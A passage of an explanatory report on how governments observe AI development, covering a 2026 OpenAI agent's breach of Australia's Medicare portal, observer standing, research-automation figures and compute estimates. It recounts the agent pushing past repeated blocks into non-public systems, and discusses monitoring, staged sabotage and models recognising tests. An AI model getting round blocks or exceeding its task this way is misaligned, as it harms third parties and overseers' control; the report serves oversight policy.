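# Observing AI development: what governing bodies must measure, how they can measure it, and how far they can vouch for what they report

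## What it means to observe AI development, and who does it

Observing AI development means gathering, interpreting and reporting information about what the newest systems can do, how much computing power went into them, how companies use them and what goes wrong. State institutes, the technical units of regulators, independent evaluators and scientific panels do this work. Governments need the results before they can sensibly regulate, pause or support AI. A body whose task is observation (an observing institution) vouches for statements of fact, or findings, and leaves those decisions to others.

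In 2026 the Australian government went almost twelve weeks without knowing that an AI system had broken into one of its websites. Anthony Albanese described the incident in New York that September (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). On 18 June, researchers at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, had set an internal model to look up public spending on medicine. The model was running as an agent, meaning it pursued a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step. It was repeatedly blocked, tried other routes, and got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it read public and non-public files and wrote its own files to an internal server.

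The damage seems to have been slight. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that the agent had reached aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, and called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). What angered the government was the delay. Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament in November, let Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstruct most of the timeline:

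| Date (Australian time) | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency behind the portal, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | 84 | Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox |
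| 15 September | 88 | They confirm the vulnerability |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it |
| 24 September | 97 | Albanese tells the public |

The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI may not have known about the incident either, although the agent was its own. Its security team found the incident by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company then knew for at least 29 days without telling anyone in Canberra. After the email arrived, the Australian government took another nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office. A legal duty to report incidents would have shortened the 29-day delay but done little about the other two.

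*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had rated two incidents besides the Medicare one "critical", and had not discovered or disclosed these two until months after they happened.

### The terms

The Medicare agent is an example of internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, in its research and operations. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and no customer could have come across it.

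Much of the worry about AI concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training one takes weeks or months, during which the developer saves versions called checkpoints. The checkpoint that testers examine may differ from the version the developer later releases to the public. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's compute without access to the model.

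An evaluation is a structured test of a model. It may test a capability, meaning what the model can do when people prompt and equip it well, or a disposition, meaning what the model tends to do when it has a choice. A model may be able to do something it tends not to do, so an observer has to ask about both. The Medicare agent was capable of getting round the portal's defences, and it showed something about its disposition when it went ahead after repeated blocks, on an errand about spending figures.

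### Detectors and effectors

Political science has terms for distinguishing observing from acting, which Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, borrowed from engineering. His teacher Andrew Dunsire had an engineering background (All Souls College, 2025), and from it Hood took the idea that any control system has three basic components: detectors, directors and effectors. In a heating system, the thermometer is the detector, the thermostat, which compares the reading with the chosen temperature, is the director, and the boiler is the effector.

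*Tools of Government* (Hood, 1983) applied the scheme to the state, with one part on how government gets information and another on how it acts on the world. Helen Margetts, who later updated the book with Hood, defined the two terms in a lecture recorded in notes by ICTlogy (2007). Detectors are all the instruments a government uses to take in information, and effectors are the tools with which it tries to affect the world outside. *Rethinking AI for Good Governance* (Margetts, 2022) adds that regulators, for example, have to be able to detect harmful behaviour in digital environments, where large firms' use of machine learning strains traditional ways of regulating.

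The same lecture notes list four resources that government tools draw on, and these help to show how limited Australia's detection was. Nodality means being at the centre of social and informational networks, so that information tends to arrive without being requested. Authority is the legal power to demand things. Treasure is money, which can buy information, among other things. Organisation is the people, skills and equipment a government can use to look for itself. Before 10 September, Australia relied on nodality alone to detect this incident, in the form of a mailbox. It began to use organisation after the email arrived, when the agency's security staff and then the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and signals intelligence agency, started to investigate.

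The response to the breach includes both detectors and effectors. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), made 18 recommendations. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which is a detector. The "significant penalties" that ministers plan, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), are effectors. The planned AI regulator would presumably have some of each.

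People disagree about whether one body should both observe AI companies and enforce the rules. A company has more reason to be guarded with an inspector who can fine it, and readers of a finding may suspect that the inspector was looking for grounds to act. However, an observer without the power to compel answers sees only what companies choose to show. Other regulated fields often split the functions between organisations, but this avoids the problems of combining them only if the observer can still compel answers or rely on another body that can.

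### The case for measuring

The proposal that governments should build and maintain such detectors for AI predates ChatGPT. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) defines measurement as gathering information that "reduces our (expected) uncertainty about something". It defines monitoring as "the process of operationalizing measurement over time", which means continuing to measure something, once there is a way to do so, and watching for change.

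Whittlestone and Clark's main example is facial recognition. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades showed that commercial systems worked better for some genders and skin types than for others. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred such systems and found large demographic disparities. Both audits measured systems at a single date, and such results go out of date as companies update their systems, so Whittlestone and Clark wanted continuous measurement instead. This would also allow comparisons between trends. If tools for attacking computer systems were improving much faster than tools for defending them, a government that tracked both would notice and could fund defence.

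The argument for observing AI development is that companies develop and deploy AI faster than governments can follow by their usual methods, such as convening experts when a problem comes up. Governments therefore learn about each new application late, know less about it than the company that sells it, and can't scrutinise it well enough to govern it. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark thought this could be fixed, because the AI field constantly produces usable data: scores on public benchmarks, research papers, and the compute behind published results. The technologies troubling governments at the time had been in research for over a decade. Governments already track inflation and road traffic, and could track this data too. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) made the same comparison with other sectors.

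They also expected measurement alone to influence companies. IBM updated its facial recognition after Gender Shades, with no regulator involved, and they expected a public ranking of systems by fairness to put similar pressure on companies. Hood's distinction between detectors and effectors is therefore less clear than it looks, since publishing a finding can change what companies do even when the observer leaves decisions to others.

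If governments did nothing, Whittlestone and Clark predicted, some version of three things would follow. Companies would exploit the gap to deploy technology that harmed third parties, and governments would lack the tools to respond. The asymmetry would widen until deployments surprised policymakers, who would then make law in a hurry and without good information. And others would fill the gap, most likely measurement schemes that the private sector paid for and that served narrow commercial interests. (Clark worked, and the paper states as much, at Anthropic, itself an AI developer.)

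These predictions are hard to score because governments did some of what the paper asked, and nobody can say what would have happened otherwise. The second has held up best. The Medicare breach surprised the Australian government, and within a day of the announcement a taskforce was working on an "urgent and immediate review". It is not yet clear whether the legislation Australia plans for 2027 will be hurried or ill-informed. The surprise came from a model that OpenAI had not released, so it did not come from a deployment in the sense that Whittlestone and Clark had in mind.

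The part of the 2021 proposal that has aged worst is its limit on government access to company information. Whittlestone and Clark said in a footnote that governments would regularly analyse what was commercially available and would not seek "privileged access to corporate information beyond the information a standard customer could expect". They allowed one partial exception, for confidential sharing between industry and government about emerging security threats. A government with only a customer's access could have tested every product OpenAI sold in June 2026 without learning anything about the agent in the Medicare portal.

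Practice has moved a long way from that footnote. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements giving the US government's AI institute access to major new models before and after release. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. Some privileged access is now an ordinary part of observing AI development, and the disputes are about how much observers get and who sets the terms.

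### A global observatory, and the observers that exist

Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023) made a sharper complaint about secrecy in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, writing that companies and others deliberately kept much of the most important work secret. They also wrote that no institution existed to advise the world on AI's risks and opportunities. They proposed an observatory modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has given governments scientific assessments since 1988, though the observatory would have to work much faster. It would keep a standardised database of incidents and a register of the AI systems with the largest effects, judged by the number of people affected, the hours they spend with the system and the stakes. It would also pool data on spending and uses, run working groups on fields such as labour and health care,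 and publish an annual report with forecasts for the next two to three years.

The observatory was to concentrate on facts and analysis and leave prescription to governments. Yet the full proposal also had it offering model laws, which is a step towards prescribing policy. *The world needs a global AI observatory*, a shorter version by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, leaves out the model laws and reads as more consistent.

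The comparison with climate science is limited because observers of AI depend more on industry for their evidence. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that the IPCC and similar bodies rely mostly on public and academic research. In AI, industry produced 51 of the most notable models of 2023 and academia 15, and industry controls most of the data about the technology's impact. Much of the published science that an AI panel summarises will therefore be what companies chose to publish.

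Nobody has built the observatory as its designers drew it. Several institutions now do parts of the job:

- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, often before release.
- CAISSI (formerly CAISI, and before that the US AI Safety Institute) does similar testing for the US government, to which it also answers.
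- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, and so combines observing with enforcing.
- METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete on their own.
- Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them.
- Epoch AI, a research group, estimates compute and tracks trends in AI, largely from public data.
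- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members, assesses existing research for governments without prescribing policy.

### Four grounds of standing

An observing institution has standing to the extent that it can give others good grounds to accept its report, and there are four such grounds. Access is what the observer can see, such as models, logs, documents and staff. Method is how it gets from that evidence to a finding, which must be competent and open enough for others to check. Independence is freedom from the people who stand to gain or lose from the finding. Mandate is a commission from someone with the authority to grant it, which entitles the observer to ask questions and gives others a reason to listen to the answers.

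The incidents of 2026 show how rarely one body has all four. OpenAI had by far the best access to its own agents, but it had no independence. Its statement that it had found no evidence of access to patient records may well be true, but Australia still had reason to run its own forensic investigation.

Transluce, an independent research lab that evaluates AI, was in nearly the opposite position. Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the lab had searched data on the open web and found agents, apparently OpenAI's, attempting a crude and unsuccessful hack of a US Department of Education website. It also found activity aimed at other federal agencies and at state government sites. Transluce found a fair amount for an outsider, including details it then brought to OpenAI's attention, but it said that some of the activity was "not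 clearly attributable to OpenAI". Traces on the open web can show that an agent was there without showing whose it was. Developers' internal logs might settle that, but Transluce had no mandate to demand them.

Strengthening one ground can weaken another. Developers control most of the access, so an evaluator that depends on their goodwill has a reason to avoid displeasing them, which weakens its independence or appears to. A legal mandate can reduce that dependence by letting the evaluator demand access instead of requesting it. A mandate without access does little, though. Australia had a national AI Safety Institute throughout the summer of 2026, and the institute learned of the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email reached a public inbox.

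## The quantities a governing body needs to measure

A governing body could measure far more about AI than it could use. Each measurement also takes money and staff time, and tries the patience of the companies that supply the data. So it makes sense to start from the decisions governments may face and work back to the data they need. They may have to decide whether a company can release a model or train a larger one, how closely people must supervise AI agents, which defences to pay for, and how to respond when an agent breaks into a government website.

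Information can reduce a regulator's uncertainty without changing its best choice. Reducing uncertainty, the criterion by which Whittlestone and Clark defined measurement, is therefore too low a standard for choosing what to measure.

### When a test is worth having

Suppose a regulator must let a company release a model now or make it wait. Waiting causes a loss of 10, in whatever unit the regulator uses for the benefits people forgo. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 200, and releasing a safe one causes none. The regulator puts the chance that this model is dangerous at 10%. Without a test, release carries an expected loss of 20 (10% of 200), so the regulator should delay the release and accept the loss of 10.

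Suppose the regulator now has a test that flags 80% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of safe ones (its specificity). Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The test would flag 80 of the dangerous models and 90 of the safe ones, and delaying those 170 would cost 1,700. It would clear the other 830, including 20 dangerous ones, and releasing them would cost 4,000. The total is 5,700, or 5.7 per model. This is 4.3 less per model than delaying everything would cost, so the regulator should pay at most 4.3 per model for the test.

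If the sensitivity is only 50%, with the same specificity, the test clears 50 dangerous models along with 810 safe ones. Releasing those 860 would cost 10,000, while delaying them would cost 8,600. Delay is then the best choice whatever the test shows, so the test has no value for this decision. A clear result lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 5.8%, but with these costs, release only makes sense below 5%.

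The value of a test also depends on how likely the regulator already thought the model was to be dangerous. Even the better test is worthless if that probability was above about 19%, because a cleared model would still be too risky to release. It is also worthless below about 0.7%, because even a flagged model would be worth releasing.

Real regulators won't have numbers this neat. Sensitivity may be the hardest to estimate, because testers have few models they know to be dangerous to try their tests on. Still, for any proposed measurement, a regulator can ask which result would change its decision. If nobody can name one, the measurement is hard to justify on the basis of that decision.

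### Seven quantities

The decisions at the start of this section call for data on seven quantities. The times in the fourth column are rough judgements.

| Quantity | Typical indicators | Who holds the data | How fast it goes stale | Decisions it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Number and location of chips; power in megawatts; training compute in FLOP; size of datasets; number of researchers; dollars spent | Chipmakers, data-centre owners, electricity companies, developers | Months | Compute thresholds, export controls, power planning |
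| Capabilities | Length of task a model can complete; scores on tests of dangerous skills | Developers, state institutes, independent evaluators | Months, or as soon as a better model appears | Release, further training, spending on defences |
| Dispositions | Share of runs in which a model deceives, sabotages or exceeds its instructions | Developers, evaluators with access | With each new checkpoint | How much agents may do without a person's approval |
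| Safeguards and security | Share of staged attacks that monitoring catches; effort it takes to get past a safeguard or steal a model | Developers, security testers | Days, if someone finds a new attack | Conditions on training and release |
| Internal use | Share of research tasks that AI leads; agent hours per human hour; actions agents may take unapproved | Developers, almost alone | A month or two | Limits on automated research, supervision inside companies |
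| Deployment and effects | Users, revenue, uses by sector and country; jobs, wages, energy use | Developers, business customers, statistical offices | Months to a year | Labour, consumer and competition policy |
| Incidents | Number and severity; days until discovery and until report | Developers, victims, users | Hours in an emergency, years for a trend | Emergency response, new rules, penalties |

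Inputs are the easiest of these to observe from outside, because chips, power lines and invoices leave traces that can be used to estimate compute. Spending gives a quick sense of scale. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The capability implied by an input figure such as compute can change quickly, though. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A legal threshold in FLOP that catches every dangerous model this year may therefore miss some next year.

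Companies can also shift inputs from one model to another. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the training work the company analysed, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, but a rise for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A regulator that tracked only Astra would have thought OpenAI's training had slowed sharply, when the total had hardly changed.

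Governing bodies need to keep updating their capability data and replacing the tests they use to collect it. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, sped up by 90% in April 2024. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for RAND, an American research organisation. Once a benchmark is saturated, the best models all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better.

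Safeguards can make up for an AI system's bad disposition, so it helps to measure the two together. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose instructing a system to sabotage experiments or hide backdoors in code, and counting how often the developer's monitoring catches it. This would measure how well the monitoring works, but not whether models try such things unprompted. Tests of disposition address that question, but models increasingly recognise tests, and Chan and colleagues warn that the results could understate the problem.

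A governing body needs to measure security before a theft happens, because theft is hard to undo. A thief needs only a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett calls verifying that weights have been deleted an unsolved problem.

Developers have data on deployment that no statistical office has. Anthropic's *Economic Research* covers how complex users' tasks are, how much autonomy people give Claude, how often it succeeds, and how use varies by country and region. Such data show what people do with one company's product, so a government that wants to know what happened to jobs has to combine them with employment statistics.

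An incident count alone leaves out a lot. It would record the Medicare breach as one incident, but not how long the breach went unnoticed and unreported.

### How much AI research AI does

Internal use deserves the closest attention, partly because outsiders see so little of it and partly because it could eventually lead to recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that this had not happened and was not inevitable. Some people hope that automated researchers would also find ways to make AI safer, but Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts doubt safety would keep pace with other advances.

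The more immediate worry for a government is that, if AI speeds up AI research, less time will pass between a warning and the event it warned about. Sarma and colleagues call this acceleration the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They think that developers are best placed to track it, but that a single company may hesitate to publish its figures for fear of rivals, regulators and bad publicity.

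Measuring automation requires a list of tasks that could be automated. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) provides one, modelled on the O\*NET database of tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. Epoch's list has more than sixty tasks, from choosing research ideas to monitoring training runs. Its staff rate each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch wanted to stop forecasters from extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. It admits that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which the list would miss.

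OpenAI and Anthropic drew on Epoch's work when they published figures about themselves in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its compute. A Chinese news report from IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives many of the figures. Quartz (2026) reported some earlier ones in June.

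| Indicator | Figure | Reported by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Over 80% at Anthropic | Quartz | Writing code is only part of research |
| Share of research work that AI leads | Anthropic: under 1% in February 2026, about 26% in August | IT之家 | Claude did the grading |
| Agent labour per workday of human labour | 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours at OpenAI in mid-August | OpenAI | Counts running time, whatever comes of it |
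| Successful 4–8 hour tasks in which a person had to intervene | Over half at OpenAI | OpenAI | Leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes |
| Staff estimates of their output with AI, compared with none | About 4 times at Anthropic (median of 130 staff, March) | Quartz | People may overestimate |
| Agent actions that monitoring blocks | About 1 in 47,000 at Anthropic in August | IT之家 | Says little unless one knows what the monitor misses |

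The 26% figure has attracted the most attention. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. An Anthropic model therefore judged how much of the company's research its models do. The figure could be too high or too low, and outsiders cannot check it.

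Part of the jump from 1% to 26% may come from the scale. A task counts as led by AI only when it moves from level 3 to level 4, so a modest improvement across many tasks can cause a sudden rise in the share led by AI. This could happen again, because at least 64% of the work was still at level 3 in August. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, with 26% at level 4 and none at level 5.

OpenAI's figures moved just as fast. Before June 2026, its agents' total running time was still below the total hours people worked in its research organisation. By mid-August it was three times as high. This supports Sarma and colleagues' argument that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

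OpenAI is fairly cautious in interpreting its numbers. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more compute than in 2025. High-level planning remained a minimal share of agents' output. As agents take over the easier work, the tasks they can't do become the bottleneck. Perhaps the most persuasive evidence is incidental. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team has cancelled them to work on other improvements.

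It is much harder to say how much faster research goes as a result. According to METR (2026), public estimates from surveys tend to be higher than those from field experiments, but it still recommends surveys because they are cheap and broad and can address questions that other methods can't. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's model had saturated most of the tests, so the company's February 2026 risk report relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff to conclude that the model could not easily replace entry-level researchers.

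Even with a perfect survey, a governing body would still have to convert each researcher's productivity into the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of that estimate and guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough. The fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported is therefore far from enough to double progress on Anthropic's conversion, but nearly enough on Redwood's. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that by August Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but did not believe it was going twice as fast.

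Governments will also want to know whether people still control the work. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of the highest priority go to a person. The low rates of blocking and escalation could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Chan and colleagues propose staging sabotage to estimate what share of it the monitor catches, which would help distinguish between these explanations. They also propose tracking the proportion of AI-generated work found to have defects, broken down by how much human review it received.

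That is one of fourteen indicators in their paper. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps as industry-wide totals, and name four promising candidates:

- how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to deploy a model
- how many times AI systems try to subvert research, and how seriously
- how companies divide compute among research activities
- compute's share of total research spending, which should rise if machines are replacing people

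Safety research's share of compute doesn't show how much effort goes into it. Anthropic points out that this research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, find that none of the companies' figures measures whether staff understand what the agents build. A person can approve AI-led work without understanding it, and a low intervention rate could mean either that the work was good or that nobody looked closely. They propose that auditors pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without AI help. If those people can't explain the research, work on it would stop until they can.

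The other gap is that neither company has proposed a threshold at which its figures would trigger limits, so a rise from 26% to 40% would change nothing that anyone has committed to. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. If "leads" counts as substantial automation, Anthropic is already halfway to that threshold. But one researcher in a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite objected that "the more concrete your red line", the less it has to do with the risk of runaway progress. A precise threshold is easy to enforce but may still be wrong, which seems a stronger reason to revise thresholds often than to have none.

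### What the published lists leave out

Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 list covers inputs, public benchmarks, deployed products and recorded harms well. They wanted governments to track who controls talent, data and computing resources, to monitor spending on AI in each sector, and to create new measures where none existed, such as in robotics. The list omits internal use and developers' security. Their rule that a government should see only what a customer sees excluded most of the evidence on both, and in 2021 there was little automated research to find. The list includes biased and unreliable behaviour, but not whether a model might deceive its own developer.

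Writing for the UK government in 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute set out categories that follow an AI system from start to finish: inputs, facts about the data and model, the processes of development and deployment, direct outputs and outcomes, and externalities (effects on people outside the transaction). The process category covers some safeguards, such as safety checklists and ethics committees. The externalities category is the most distinctive and includes carbon emissions, lost privacy and the loss of skills among users. Because the list is built around a product and its effects on society, it has no obvious place for a model that never leaves the company. The institute's proposal that government ask developers for notice before large training runs comes close to covering such models. Its concern about lost skills also applies to developers' own researchers, and Bodkin and colleagues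 want to test for that loss.

Barnett's list in *The Closing Window* is much narrower because it serves a single decision, whether to restrain AI development. He wants governments to know where the chips are, who can make more of them, what the models can do, how far research automation has gone, which incidents have occurred, and how rival countries are progressing. Effects on jobs and consumers appear almost only as influences on public support for restraint. Dispositions are missing too, which makes sense because his plan is to prevent anyone from training a model capable of catastrophe. A government would need to know how such models behave if it instead planned to let companies train them under supervision.

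Barnett also measures whether a government could still act if it wanted to, which the other two lists mostly ignore. Inspectors could realistically watch a million chips if they were in ten large data centres, but not if they were scattered among thousands of small buyers, even though the total compute is the same.

### Data for decisions nobody has foreseen

Measuring only what could change a decision works only for decisions that someone has already thought of. A government that listed the decisions it might face in 2021 would probably have left out whether to limit the research a company's agents do, and would then have had no earlier figures to compare with when the question came up in 2026. Whittlestone and Clark made a related point about convening experts to study new problems, which is that often nobody knows a problem exists until continuous monitoring detects it.

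Barnett also argues that there are no clear points of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell whether a model could automate enough research to produce a dangerous successor. Governments might learn where a threshold was only after passing it. So even a government with no plan to restrain AI has a reason to track chips now, because it may change its mind and scattered chips are hard to find again.

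This reply is right, but it could justify collecting almost anything. The earlier example shows roughly how much preparation is reasonable. Being able to run the better test would be worth 4.3 to a government that was certain to face that release decision. If there is a one in twenty chance that it will someday face the decision, that ability is worth about 0.2 today (a twentieth of 4.3), which justifies cheap preparations but not expensive ones.

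Governing bodies also need to consider whether data could be recovered later. If a developer keeps its old checkpoints, testers can measure in 2028 what a 2026 model could do. But nobody can find out how many agent actions a person reviewed in a given month, where a batch of chips went, or who was able to copy a model's weights unless someone recorded it at the time. Those records need to be kept even before anyone knows how they will be used. A government could require companies to keep them without handing them over, which would cost less and raise fewer concerns about trade secrets, while still preserving evidence for investigators.

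## Estimating computing power and training runs from outside

Compute is the easiest AI input to estimate from outside, because a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Data and algorithms are harder to observe, since a dataset fits on a shelf of disks and a better algorithm may be known to only a few researchers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that a standard Nvidia rack of 72 chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and the cooling equipment is usually visible outside the building. Few companies can make the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) counts only one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain.

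An outsider can calculate a model's training compute directly from its size and the amount of data it learned from. If they know only how much power a data centre has, they can work out how long a training run of a given size would take there.

### From a model's size to its compute

For most large language models, training compute is about 6 × N × D. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. A model with 10¹² parameters (a trillion) and 2 × 10¹³ training tokens (20 trillion) therefore needs

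6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N has to be the number of active parameters. If a model uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, counting all of them overestimates its compute tenfold.

The main European threshold is far below this example. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, which helps to identify which models count as general-purpose. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked.

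The example model's training compute is 12 times the EU's threshold but only 20% above California's. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) accepts a developer's estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, the true figure could be from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model would clearly be over the EU's threshold, but it might not be over California's.

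Estimators also have to know which compute counts toward the threshold. If a developer generates 100 pieces of private training data and keeps the best ten, the Commission expects it to count the compute for all 100. The developer can leave out compute used for evaluations and failed experiments. If it distils a smaller model from a larger "parent" model, by training the smaller one on the larger one's outputs, it can also leave out the compute that trained the parent. A distilled model can therefore stay under the threshold even if much of its ability comes from compute that was left out.

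Developers have to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that they will. An outside estimate is useful mainly for finding a developer that should have notified the Commission and didn't. The companies with the most advanced closed models generally don't publish the number of parameters (N) or training tokens (D), so outsiders have to start from the hardware.

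### From megawatts to days

The hardware version of the calculation multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they run and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieve on average. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Take Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts its IT power, the power available to computing equipment, at 946 megawatts. Suppose that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and runs at 35% utilisation.

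- 946,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 676,000 chips
- 676,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second
- 10²⁶ ÷ (2.4 × 10²⁰) ≈ 420,000 seconds, or about five days

The chip figures are out of date, though. They roughly fit the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its peak is 989 trillion FLOP per second, according to the Commission's guidelines. Colossus 2 uses newer chips. Epoch AI matched its satellite images to a SpaceX financial filing that describes about 440,000 of these newer chips. Dividing the site's totals by that number gives about 2.2 kilowatts and 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip. The site has a third fewer chips than the first estimate assumed, but each is five times as fast.

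With these figures, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about a day and a half in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise, the chips run at half the speed and the same run takes three days. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can reach a legal threshold in half the time.

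Errors in the assumptions multiply. Each row of the table adds a source of uncertainty to those above it. The range for IT power comes from Epoch AI, and the ranges for utilisation and share of the site are illustrative.

| Source of uncertainty | Range | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | First estimate as it stands | 4.9 days |
| IT power | Up to 1.4 times higher or lower | 3.5 to 6.9 days |
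| Chips | H100s at 16 bits, or Colossus 2's chips at 8 bits | 1.1 to 6.9 days |
| Utilisation | 25% to 50% | 18 hours to 9.6 days |
| Share of the site given to the run | 25% to 100% | 18 hours to 38 days |

The extremes would require every error to go in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel, so two that are each likely to stay within a factor of 1.4 combine to a factor of about 1.6, rather than the 2 that simple multiplication would give. The last row is the hardest to narrow from outside because Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, and satellite images don't show how they divide it. Epoch AI also warns in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the figures show capacity, not the power a site draws. It says average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, and has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to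 1,246 megawatts.

This kind of estimate is much better at ruling out training runs than at detecting them. A site with 10 megawatts and the same chips as Colossus 2 would need more than four months for 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilisation, even if it did nothing else. A site with 946 megawatts could finish the run within a week, but an observer couldn't tell from the estimate whether it had done so or had spent that week serving chatbot users.

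### Finding the data centres

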